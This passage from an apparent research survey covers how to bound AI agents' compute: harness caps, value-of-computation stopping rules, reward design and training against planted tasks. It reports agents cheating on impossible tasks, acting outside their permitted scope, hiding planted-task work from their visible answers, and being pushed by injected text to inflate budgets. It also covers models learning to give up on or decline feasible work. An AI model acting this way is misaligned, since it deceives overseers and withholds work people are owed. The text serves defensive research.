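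Public tool servers rarely include limits of their own. Zhang and colleagues scanned the code of 3,830 projects that provide or connect tools through the Model Context Protocol and found a recognizable safeguard in only 71. This is little evidence of how well agents are protected, because the researchers argue that the limit belongs in the harness, and a hostile server would be unlikely to enforce one.

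### Should the harness do this alone?

Only the harness can guarantee a bound. A planted message can cause a model to request another hundred calls, but it can't change a count that the model has no access to. The same cap still works when a company replaces the model. Zhang and colleagues add that the harness is the only component that has the task's state and budget and controls whether to make another call. They would let a user lower a limit set by an employer or provider, but not raise it. They don't accept a model's report of its progress as a reason to release more money.

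The objection to a cap is that it measures spending but not the value of the work. The ten-cent cap ended nine of 24 sound runs before they finished. A cap can also help an attacker who wants to cause disruption, because padding that uses up the budget ends the user's task. And a cap does nothing until spending reaches it, so an agent that finds after $1 of a $50 budget that its task is impossible can still waste the other $49. Lowering the cap would reduce that waste but end more sound runs.

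*Bounded Autonomy* and *Persistent Billable State* both show that a harness can do better when it can verify progress, but their experiments used tasks with steps that a program could check. For research, design or a difficult bug, often only a model is available to judge progress, either the one doing the work or another.

There is therefore a convincing case for having the harness enforce the maximum, but a much weaker one for having it decide when to stop below that maximum. Letting the model stop early doesn't weaken the cap, because the harness still stops a model that wrongly continues. The model may still give up on work it could have finished, which no cap can prevent.

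## When a model should stop, ask or decline

A cap limits how much compute a run can use, but an agent below the cap still has to decide whether another step is worthwhile. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general answer in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each computation as an action that uses resources, and held that an agent should continue only while the expected improvement in its later actions outweighs the resources used. This net benefit is usually called the *value of computation*.

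For a task that an agent either solves or doesn't, the rule is to continue while

(chance that the next step solves the task) × (value of a solution) > cost of the next step.

Money already spent doesn't appear in the rule, because stopping doesn't bring it back.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a task has an 80% chance of being solvable. If it is, the number of tokens needed to solve it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50,000, so each further token has the same small chance of finishing the job. A solution is worth $10 to the principal, and tokens cost $10 per million.

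Let *p* be the initial chance that the task is solvable, *m* the mean solving time, *V* the value of a solution and *c* the cost of a token. A solvable task is still unsolved after *t* tokens with probability exp(−*t*/*m*), while an infeasible one is certain to be unsolved. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a task is solvable after *t* tokens of failure is

*q*(*t*) = *p* exp(−*t*/*m*) / [*p* exp(−*t*/*m*) + 1 − *p*].

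The next token solves the task with probability *q*(*t*)/*m*, so the agent should continue while *V* × *q*(*t*)/*m* > *c*, or equivalently while

*q*(*t*) > *cm*/*V*.

Here *cm* is the average cost of solving a solvable task, which is 50 cents. The agent should therefore stop when the chance that the task is solvable falls to 0.50/10, or 5%. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = *m* × ln[*p*/(1 − *p*) × (*V*/(*cm*) − 1)] = 50,000 × ln(4 × 19) ≈ 216,500 tokens,

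which cost $2.17.

| Tokens used without success | Chance that the task is solvable | Expected gain from 1,000 more tokens | Their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 16.0 cents | 1 cent |
| 50,000 | 60% | 11.9 cents | 1 cent |
| 100,000 | 35% | 7.0 cents | 1 cent |
| 150,000 | 17% | 3.3 cents | 1 cent |
| 200,000 | 7% | 1.4 cents | 1 cent |
| 216,500 | 5% | 1.0 cent | 1 cent |
| 250,000 | 3% | 0.5 cents | 1 cent |

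An agent that follows this rule abandons one solvable task in 76 and gains an average of $7.07 per task after costs. Stopping at 100,000 tokens would lower the average gain to $6.37 and stopping at 400,000 would lower it to $6.80, so in this example quitting much too early loses more money than quitting much too late.

If the task were certain to have a solution, each token would always be worth 20 times its cost, and the agent would never have a reason to stop. Its only reason to stop is the growing probability that no solution exists.

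Without caching or compaction, a real agent should stop sooner than it would if every turn took the same amount of compute, because later turns take more. In the earlier hundred-turn example, the agent reads about 21 times as much text on the last turn as on the first.

### When solving times have a long tail

Under the exponential distribution, very few solvable tasks take very long. Suppose instead that the chance that a solvable task is still unsolved after *t* tokens is 1/(1 + *t*/50,000)². The mean is still 50,000 tokens, but more tasks finish quickly and a few take far longer. The table compares when to stop under each assumption.

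| Value of a solution | Stopping point, exponential | Stopping point, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 217,000 tokens ($2.17) | 209,000 tokens ($2.09) |
| $100 | 334,000 tokens ($3.34) | 529,000 tokens ($5.29) |
| $1,000 | 449,000 tokens ($4.49) | 1.21 million tokens ($12.07) |

With a long tail, a long failure is weaker evidence that the task is impossible, since some solvable tasks take that long. But a solvable task that has already taken a long time probably needs much more. For a $10 solution these two effects nearly cancel, although the agent abandons 3.7% of solvable tasks instead of 1.3%. For more valuable solutions, the long tail justifies much more work. Each tenfold increase in value more than doubles the stopping point, whereas under the exponential assumption it adds only about 115,000 tokens.

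Looking one step ahead also fails when the early steps can't succeed by themselves. If a proof needs at least a million tokens, the first thousand have no chance of finishing it, so the simple rule would reject every such proof. Russell and Wefald recognized that judging steps singly can undervalue computations that pay off only in combination. The agent should instead compare plans, choosing the stopping point *T* that maximizes

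*V* × (chance of a solution by *T*) − *c* × (expected tokens used by *T*).

Agents don't know these probabilities exactly, but they have better evidence than the token count. A missing payment tool can lower the chance of success to almost zero before any work begins. Getting the same error on the fifth identical attempt is stronger evidence of failure than trying five different ideas that didn't work.

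Telling a model the penalty for each tool call doesn't reliably make it stop when another call isn't worthwhile. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang and colleagues told agents that each tool call carried a penalty of 0.05 and a correct answer earned a reward of 1. A search was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. Three small models still tended to wait until their last permitted action to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of what it had found, and its success rate was comparable to that achieved when the harness enforced the stop.

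Better forecasts may not be enough either. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to estimate its chances, its estimates favored answering immediately at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them.

### What to do instead of continuing

An agent can answer briefly when more work would add little. If a word problem is missing a number, one sentence pointing that out is more useful than thousands of tokens guessing what the user meant. But a short answer is a poor substitute for a long manual the user wants, because most of the manual's value is in its length.

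If the extra work comes from planted text, the agent should skip that work and still do the principal's task, because refusing the whole request would let the attacker block the task. The agent should also briefly mention the planted text so that the principal can stop using that source.

When an agent has done something useful but can't finish, it should return the partial work and state what is missing. With the two contradictory tests described earlier, it could make the other tests pass and name the two that conflict, so the developer can quickly fix the mistake. The agent should also list what it tried so that the next attempt doesn't repeat it.

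An agent can reasonably ask for more budget when it is close to its limit but estimates that further work would justify the extra compute. The request should state how much the agent has used, what that achieved, how much more it is requesting and its estimated chance of success. The harness should supply the usage figures, since it has an exact count.

Declining at the outset is appropriate when the agent needs little compute to recognize that a task is infeasible. Ordinary doubt isn't a sufficient reason to decline. In the worked example, starting is worthwhile whenever the task has more than a 5% chance of being solvable. If the task is feasible but seems to need too much compute, the agent should usually give an estimate and ask, because it may not know how much the principal values the result.

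### Why stopping matters beyond the bill

An agent that can't finish a task within its permissions may look for a way around them. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts. Each attempt can complete the task, stop safely, take effect outside the agent's permitted scope, or lead to another attempt. If a task is infeasible and nothing outside the agent stops it, the chance that it eventually acts outside its scope is

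*e*/(*e* + *g*),

where *e* is the chance of an out-of-scope action on each attempt and *g* is the chance of a safe stop. If both are 1%, half of all unlimited runs end with an out-of-scope action. Raising *g* to 9% lowers that to one in ten.

Allowing more attempts never lowers this risk. If both chances are 1%, the risk is about 9% after 10 attempts and 17% after 20. These illustrative figures assume constant chances, and Bouke warns that an agent may behave differently when it knows how many attempts remain.

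Bouke also reviewed 22 incidents in which agents acted, or tried to act, outside their permitted scope. In 13, the agent continued when it could have stopped, and 6 involved tasks that it couldn't complete within its scope. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict their specifications. Letting models abort these tasks reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. Since an honest agent couldn't pass the tests, the result doesn't show whether being able to abort would also make models abandon feasible work.

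An agent has to stop more often on infeasible tasks in particular, because stopping more often on all tasks also lowers its success rate on feasible ones. Suppose each attempt at a feasible task has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of an out-of-scope action. Raising the chance of a safe stop on each attempt from 1% to 9% lowers the eventual success rate from 71% to 33%.

### Who may set the value or raise the budget

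The stopping point depends on what a solution is worth, so anyone who can change that value can make the agent work longer. In the long-tail example, if text on a web page led the agent to value a $10 answer at $1,000, a failing run would grow from 209,000 tokens to 1.21 million. Only the principal, who pays for the compute, should be able to set the value or raise the budget.

Text from outside can still provide evidence about the task. If a server returns a message that it will be back in five minutes, the agent can reasonably raise its estimate of success and wait. But it should ignore a message from the same server that the user has approved another million tokens. An attacker can also fake evidence that the task will succeed, so the agent must stay within its budget even when its estimate is wrong.

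OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, supports this division. It gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them. It also describes a limit on output tokens that only OpenAI's or the developer's messages can set, although OpenAI was still building support for it. The model decides when to end its turn within that limit but can't raise it.

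OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged and noted a new rule against using delegation to get around restrictions. That rule should apply to budgets too. An agent with $5 left could give a sub-agent $2 of it, but starting a sub-agent shouldn't create a new $5 budget.

Requests to use less compute need less scrutiny than requests to use more, but they still need some. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a similar distinction: if a message in the user's turn claims to come from the company deploying the model, Claude can be less wary of it when it asks for more caution than when it asks for less. For text on a web page, though, the safer direction isn't always obvious. A planted message that a task is impossible could make an agent abandon good work, so the agent should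 check the claim.

### Budgets that grow on request

A principal can allow for hard tasks without approving a large budget at the start. Suppose the total budget starts at 10,000 tokens and doubles each time the principal renews it. Seven renewals raise it to 1.28 million, enough for a task that needs a million. If each renewal added only 10,000 tokens, the same task would need 99 renewals.

At $10 per million tokens, the first renewal adds 10 cents to the budget and the seventh adds $6.40. A principal who approves the early requests out of habit may not notice how quickly the amounts grow. Seventeen renewals would raise the budget to 1.3 billion tokens, or about $13,000. Software that approves every request therefore removes the bound. If nobody replies to a request, the agent should save its work and stop.

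Doubling the token budget at each request can also grant more than is worthwhile. In the worked example with exponential solving times, the fifth request comes at 160,000 tokens, when the task has only a 14% chance of being solvable. Using another 56,500 tokens would gain 42 cents on average after costs, but using another 160,000 would lose about 10 cents. The agent should ask for only 56,500 tokens, or accept the full 160,000 and still stop after 56,500.

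Asking for approval also costs money. If a person's time is worth $60 an hour and each decision takes a minute, one question costs $1, as much as 100,000 tokens. Seven questions would cost $7, more than half the $12.80 token budget the person approves. Starting at 160,000 tokens reduces the number of questions to three. The starting budget should therefore cover most ordinary tasks of that type, so that the agent asks only about unusual ones.

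### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to be honest about unfinished work. Anthropic wants Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude shouldn't give a worse answer while implying that it is the best available. It doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it shouldn't hide that it is declining. In its 2025 document, OpenAI tells a model to say explicitly when it can't fulfill an instruction and then attempt the remaining ones, or to refuse if it can't proceed.

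Both companies also want models to ask when something important is unclear. OpenAI recommends asking clarifying questions, where appropriate, when an action depends heavily on assumptions about what the user wants. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision says a model should also check when it expects that a person might not endorse their own request on reflection. That seems to cover an agent about to spend $50 on a task the user probably expects to cost $1. But Anthropic also lists unnecessary check-ins on simple agentic tasks among the behaviors that make Claude annoying and less useful.

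Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under this requirement, an honest failure is the correct result on an infeasible task. The company plans to use the code to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

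These documents describe how developers want models to behave, and are weak evidence of how models actually behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match its constitution, and OpenAI said in 2025 that its production models didn't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Giving up too soon, and overruling the user

The most serious objection to teaching models to stop is that they will give up on hard tasks. In the worked example, though, some errors do little harm. An agent that initially put the chance that a task was solvable at 50% instead of 80% would stop at 147,000 tokens and lose an average of 16 cents per task.

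Errors in estimating difficulty do more damage. If the true mean solving time were 500,000 tokens, the agent should continue to about 693,000. An agent using an estimate of 50,000 would stop at 216,500 and abandon 65% of the solvable tasks, compared with 25% at the correct stopping point. Lin and colleagues found that models underestimate how much more compute they will need more often than they overestimate it. Teaching the stopping rule to models that now continue for too long could therefore make them quit too early, unless their estimates also improve.

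Stopping early can be unhelpful, and Anthropic warns Claude never to see an unhelpful response as automatically safe. But if the agent saves its work and explains why it stopped, the principal can approve more budget and let it continue, whereas nobody can recover the money spent on a wasted run. This argument is weaker for an overnight job, when a mistaken stop at midnight may lose eight hours. A principal who expects to be away should set a larger budget in advance.

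Another objection is that people who pay for compute should decide how to use it. They should, and the rule depends on how much they value the result. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants models to follow a chain of command, even when some people disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, also lists faithfulness to human intent as one of its five values. If a user hears that a proof has a 1% chance of success and still wants to spend $500 on it, the agent should do the work.

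The user needs that estimate to make a real choice, so the agent should give it before spending most of the money. If someone else is paying, as with a company's public chatbot, the user can ask for a longer attempt but can't authorize it. Even when the user pays for everything, approving another million tokens only authorizes the spending and doesn't give the agent permission to enter a system that was off limits.

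## Training models to bound their own effort

Developers train reasoning models largely by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and coding, the score is usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. How long the model works is mostly a by-product of that scoring.

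### Why rewarding only correct answers lengthens reasoning

Under this scoring, a correct answer earns 1 whether it took 500 tokens or 50,000. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that such an objective depends only on the chance of success and doesn't distinguish early solutions from late ones. If a thousand more tokens raise that chance even slightly, training favors using them. Saying that a task is impossible scores 0, like a wrong answer, so a stuck model loses nothing by continuing or guessing.

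A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), adds to the pressure toward longer answers. It generates several answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length, so training discourages each token of a wrong 10,000-token answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) drops this step because it can encourage longer failed attempts.

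Developers usually limit the length of each training attempt to save compute, and an attempt that reaches the limit without an answer scores 0. This teaches the model to finish in time, but the model gets no credit for recognizing that a task is hopeless.

### Charging for length

The simplest remedy is to subtract a price *λ* for each token:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − *λ* × tokens.

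Another step is now worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than the penalty for its tokens. This is the value-of-computation rule with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Many versions of the length penalty apply only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form, in which the reward is 1 − *γ* × tokens for a correct answer, where *γ* is a small constant, and 0 for a wrong one. This shortens successful reasoning, but a failed attempt scores 0 whether it uses 100 tokens or 100,000, so the penalty doesn't train the model to abandon an impossible task early. The paper also reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

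Choosing the size of the length penalty is difficult too. *LACONIC* (2026) describes a penalty that adjusts during training to keep a model's average answer length near a chosen budget. This worked for budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but controlling the average doesn't limit the length of any single answer.

A uniform penalty on reasoning length also doesn't account for how much the benefit of reasoning varies between questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often three small Qwen3 models solved them. Reasoning length made a clear difference on questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, but very little on easier or harder ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced models to reason for set lengths of up to 16,000 tokens. Past about 7,000 tokens, extra reasoning changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and models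 reached that point sooner on easier problems.

### Training to a stated length

A model can also learn to follow a budget given in its prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a target length to each training problem and used the reward

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − tokens used|.

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by about 3,300 lowers the reward as much as a wrong answer does. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. A correct answer that exactly meets the target earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a longer one earns less. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so L1-Max doesn't reward giving up early either.

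The trained model had 1.5 billion parameters. On mathematics, its average output length was within about 3% of the target, but on other subjects the error was 20 to 40%. The exact-length version was about 1% less accurate than a comparable model trained without length targets, and L1-Max matched that model. These tests only covered targets up to 3,600 tokens. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger-scale use of the same rewards, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

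Models appear to need training to keep to a budget. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found that models without such training largely ignored a budget in the prompt. *CODA* (2026) notes that L1 also needs someone to choose the budget. Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource consumption threats describes an alternative in which the model declares its own budget and is rewarded for keeping to it. This cut tokens by up to 40.9% on mathematics and raised accuracy by 2.3%.

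Lamb and colleagues extended the idea to agents, which must spread one budget over many turns. Before each turn, the agent sees its total and remaining budget, measured in tokens, tool calls or steps. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, using eleven reward designs. Penalizing agents for exceeding the budget made them succeed within it much more often than rewarding success alone, and the improvement held for budgets that hadn't appeared in training.

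No design was best on every measure. A gradual penalty that starts at the budget limit most often gave the highest success rate at a given budget. A fixed reward of −1 for going over budget generally kept agents within budget most reliably. Under that rule, failing within budget scores 0 and failing over budget scores −1, so an agent that can't succeed has a reason to stop before the limit, but no reason to stop well before it. Only the designs that penalize budget use from the start, including in failed runs, reward an agent for giving up after a tenth of its budget.

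Developers now use related methods to train large models. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 trained a separate version of the model for each effort level, with a step penalty for exceeding its limit, and then trained one model to imitate them all. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model trained with an effort setting and a linear length penalty. The model's success rate on a software engineering test kept rising up to an effort setting of 512, where it solved 41% of tasks on the first attempt.

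### Matching effort to difficulty

Other methods adjust the penalty to each problem, using the model's success rate as a measure of difficulty. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty on a correct answer is proportional to *r*^*γ*, where *r* is the share of attempts that succeed and *γ* is a constant. If *γ* is 1, a problem the model solves in seven of eight attempts carries seven times the penalty of one it solves in one of eight.

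*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) sets each problem's budget at the median length of earlier correct answers. The penalty for exceeding it grows with the success rate, and training alternates between phases with and without the penalty so that the model keeps exploring. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports that models tend to answer the hardest problems too briefly and rewards longer answers on those.

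All three methods have trouble with impossible tasks. An impossible task has a success rate of zero, which makes it look like the hardest solvable task. Nanbeige's penalty then disappears, and the reward in *Balancing the Reasoning Load* most strongly favors longer answers. Training on success rates alone could therefore teach a model to work longest on impossible tasks.

A shared token budget discourages wasted effort without penalizing individual tokens. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), a model has to solve several problems in one answer, for example three problems in 5,120 tokens. Tokens used on one problem aren't available for the next, which *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calls an opportunity cost. Failed attempts use up the budget too, so a model that gives up quickly on an impossible first problem has more tokens left for the other two.

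### An untrained alternative

*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) controls reasoning without changing the model. It first has a model estimate the question's difficulty and convert that into a token deadline. While the main model reasons, software inserts a message at least every 250 tokens or so with the number of tokens used and left. If the model hasn't answered by the deadline, the software makes it answer immediately.

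The table gives the results for five models. "Excess tokens" are those beyond the shortest correct answer that any tested model gave to the same question.

| Model | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Average excess tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 94% | 80% | 11,248 → 1,021 |
| R1-8B | 92% | 80% | 5,755 → 1,148 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 80% | 79% | 3,698 → 693 |
| R1-7B | 73% | 81% | 4,001 → 948 |
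| R1-1.5B | 50% | 80% | 4,262 → 882 |

The savings are large, but the two most accurate models lost 12 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. All five models finished between 79% and 81%, which suggests that the deadlines limited accuracy more than the models' abilities did. ThoughtTerminator also requires an answer at the deadline, so a model given an infeasible task would stop sooner but guess, unless the final message allowed it to say that it couldn't answer.

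Interrupting a model's reasoning to force an answer works best when the model already has one. When Zavidnyi and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 56 percentage points on graduate-level science questions but by only 9 on AIME competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning with the same limit raised the AIME score by 35 points, because training, unlike interruption, taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens.

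*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes a more selective way to intervene. The method uses the model's attention, meaning which earlier text the model draws on, to distinguish useful reflection from excessive reflection and repetition.

### Training against planted tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, trained four small models to ignore tasks planted in their prompts. They inserted mathematics problems, puzzles and coding tasks into ordinary prompts, collected answers from several models and kept the answers that stayed on the user's task. Training the small models to imitate about 5,100 of these answers produced most of the benefit, and further training on 1,500 pairs of good and bad answers added a little.

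A model can learn to answer correctly under attack and still do a lot of unnecessary work. Accuracy under attack improved greatly, but the study didn't score compute, and its token counts are much less encouraging. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy under attack rose from 4.5% to 57.8%. The trained model used about 2,200 tokens under attack, close to the 1,800 that the original model used without one. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 7.2% to 55.1%, but the trained model used 12,100 tokens under attack, compared with 2,200 for the original model without one.

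The planted tasks also conflicted with the user's task, so the model couldn't complete both. An OverThink decoy leaves the answer correct, so training scored on accuracy would hardly penalize a model for solving the decoy. For that kind of attack, the reward also has to depend on how many tokens the model uses.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to have the same internal state with and without injected text, just before it starts writing its reasoning. This improved resistance to attackers who adapt to the defense, but the aim was to block injected instructions in general, not to save compute.

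Ordinary reinforcement learning may make models more likely to work on planted tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B and concluded that the one trained on correct answers did better without an attack and worse under one. They suggest it had learned to persist, even on irrelevant work. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models and the paper's table contradicts its text, probably because the column labels are swapped.

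### A reward for honest stopping

A developer can reward stopping directly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an honest statement that the model is stopping earns *s*, and a failure earns 0. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *C* its expected length in tokens and *λ* the price of a token. Attempting the task earns *p* − *λC* on average and stopping immediately earns *s*, so the model should attempt the task only when

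*p* > *s* + *λC*.

If the expected cost *λC* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.2, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 25%. Raising *s* to 0.9 moves the threshold to 95%, which teaches the model to give up on anything it isn't almost sure of. If *s* is 0 and tokens carry no penalty, any chance of success justifies an attempt, so the model learns to persist. It also learns to bluff, because stopping honestly earns nothing. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average, so *s* has to be higher than that for an honest stop to earn more than guessing.

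The model can also start a task and stop later. Suppose the next step costs *c* and has a chance *q* of solving the task. If the step fails, the model can still stop and collect *s*. Continuing is better when *q* + (1 − *q*)*s* − *c* > *s*, which simplifies to

*q*(1 − *s*) > *c*.

If there is no penalty for using tokens, then *c* is 0 and continuing is better whenever the next step has any chance of success. A reward for stopping honestly would then teach the model to admit failure only after using its whole token allowance. Training it to admit failure early also requires a penalty on tokens.

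The table applies this rule to the earlier example. In that example, 80% of tasks are solvable, and those take 50,000 tokens on average. A solution is worth $10, and tokens cost $10 per million.

| Reward for stopping, *s* | When the model stops | Solvable tasks it abandons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 216,500 tokens | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 179,000 tokens | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 69,000 tokens | 25% |
| 0.95 | It never starts | 100% |

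Moderate values of *s* do little harm here, but the harm grows quickly as *s* approaches 1.

Training adds a further danger because *p* reflects what the model can do now, not what it could learn to do. If the model solves 10% of a set of hard problems and *s* is 0.2, it earns more by declining them all, and then it produces no more successes to learn from. Something similar happened in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban training, where the model could end up calling every task impossible.

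The developer can avoid this by paying *s* only when the task really is infeasible. If the model thinks there is a chance *u* that the task is infeasible, stopping earns *us* on average, and the rule becomes

*p* > *us* + *λC*.

When *u* is 2%, *s* is 0.2 and the expected cost is 0.05, the threshold falls from 25% to 5.4%, so the model keeps attempting problems it solves 10% of the time. This works only when someone knows which tasks are infeasible, which is rarely the case for open research problems.

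### What to train on

These results suggest training on a mix of easy, hard, infeasible and planted tasks, but experiments so far have tested only parts of that mix.

Easy tasks teach a model to answer briefly, and hard, solvable ones teach it that long work can be worthwhile. The length limit on hard tasks must let correct attempts finish, or the model will learn to stop early on the problems that need more time. Zavidnyi and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Training on difficult mathematics lowered its AIME score by 22 percentage points when it later had 64,000 tokens, but training on school-level problems lowered it by only 7. The easier training also produced a smaller gain at the 8,000-token limit, 12 points compared with 41.

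A model trained without infeasible tasks never sees a case where stopping is the right result. Each infeasible task should have a solvable version that differs by a single number or tool, so that the model has to look for the missing part instead of relying on the style of the question. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) suggests exposing models to incomplete or contradictory premises for this reason, but only as an untested idea. The labels also need checking. About 5% of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues tried to make infeasible by removing tools were still feasible, and rewarding a model for stopping on those would teach it to give up on feasible tasks.

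Planted tasks teach a model to skip the irrelevant work and complete the user's request. Training also needs tasks in which the agent must follow instructions in a file, such as the build steps in a README, or the model may learn to ignore all instructions in files. If half the training tasks are impossible, the model will probably expect impossible tasks far too often in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's plan for graders

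In its August 2026 account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to keep to their original task and permissions over long runs.

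The word "correctly" matters because it corresponds to giving the reward *s* only on infeasible tasks. But this requires knowing which tasks are broken. A grader that accepted a claim of impossibility for all 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved would have rewarded many false claims, since probably only a few of the tasks were impossible. One partial solution is to require evidence that a program can check, such as the missing file or the two conflicting tests.

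OpenAI wrote that its next generation of models was already incorporating many of its alignment advances, but it gave no figures for the graders' effect. It did find that giving a model ChatGPT's instructions and harness could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. This suggests that training is not the only way to change what an agent does when it is stuck.

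### Accuracy lost on long problems

Training a model with a length limit can permanently reduce what it gains from extra time. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this "budget internalization". The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME problems before and after training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Tokens allowed in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
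| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would see a fivefold improvement and miss the loss of accuracy. The trained model averaged about 6,000 tokens even when allowed 64,000, while the original averaged 27,000. Making a model reason for longer didn't restore the accuracy. When the researchers made a version trained at 4,000 tokens continue past its answer, it used about 2,600 more tokens and did no better on AIME.

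The drop in score was much smaller on other subjects. With 64,000 tokens available, the model trained at 8,000 lost 2.2 percentage points on the science questions and 1 point on coding problems. Its answers were less than half as long on science and about a fifth as long on coding, which many users would consider a good trade.

The cause seems to be training on reasoning that the limit cut short. Imitating artificially shortened reasoning produced the same loss of accuracy, but imitating naturally short reasoning didn't. No change the researchers tried kept both the full gain at the training limit and the original accuracy at 64,000 tokens. Varying the budget during training might help, since Beam's model kept improving at high effort, but that was a different model trained on different tasks.

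### Readability and resistance to other attacks

Shorter reasoning can also be harder to monitor. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes an extreme case, where the model reasons in a reserved set of symbols instead of ordinary language. An ordinary length penalty doesn't require that, but it rewards leaving out words that only help a human reader. This matters because the reasoning may contain the only sign of an attack. Zhang and colleagues studied planted tasks and found that in 75% of the distracted DeepSeek-R1 responses they classified, the model worked on the planted task in its reasoning and hid this in its answer.

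Less reasoning may also make a model easier to manipulate. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while under attack. When the rules were unambiguous, such as when a web page told the model to output a certain word, the attacks' success rate usually fell as reasoning increased, often to almost zero. Human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to break o1-preview's rules at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, though the three middle levels hardly differed. Extra reasoning didn't help much when the rules were open to interpretation.

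The researchers changed the amount of reasoning at run time and didn't train any model to be brief, so the risk from length penalties is an inference. A model that learned to reason efficiently might lose nothing. The researchers also found that an attacker can make other attacks more effective by telling a model to think less, which is a reason to keep untrusted text from lowering a model's effort as well as raising it.

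More reasoning isn't always safer. Zaremba and colleagues noticed that models sometimes got stuck in unproductive thought, which they call "nerd sniping". At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of typical length. Cutting those runs short might save compute without weakening the model's resistance to attacks, unless the same thing made the runs long and the attacks succeed.

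Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that extra reasoning also protects smaller open models, but makes them less robust if the reasoning is exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute helps most when a model has already trained on similar attacks. That is another reason to include planted tasks in training, because a model that recognizes them should need less reasoning to resist them.

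## Testing the bound without losing hard tasks

A test of a bound has to catch both agents that give up too early and agents that run too long. If it scores only compute use, an agent that gives up immediately wins, and if it scores only completed tasks, it never rewards stopping. In *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that a completion score can't show whether the agent should have gone ahead. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 79 didn't distinguish running out of budget from failing. If a test makes neither distinction, an agent that stops after two turns because a tool is missing gets the same zero as one that uses its whole budget without finishing.

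### Pairs that differ in one thing

Testing paired versions of a task can catch both errors. The versions are identical except for one change, so any consistent difference in the agent's behavior comes from that change.

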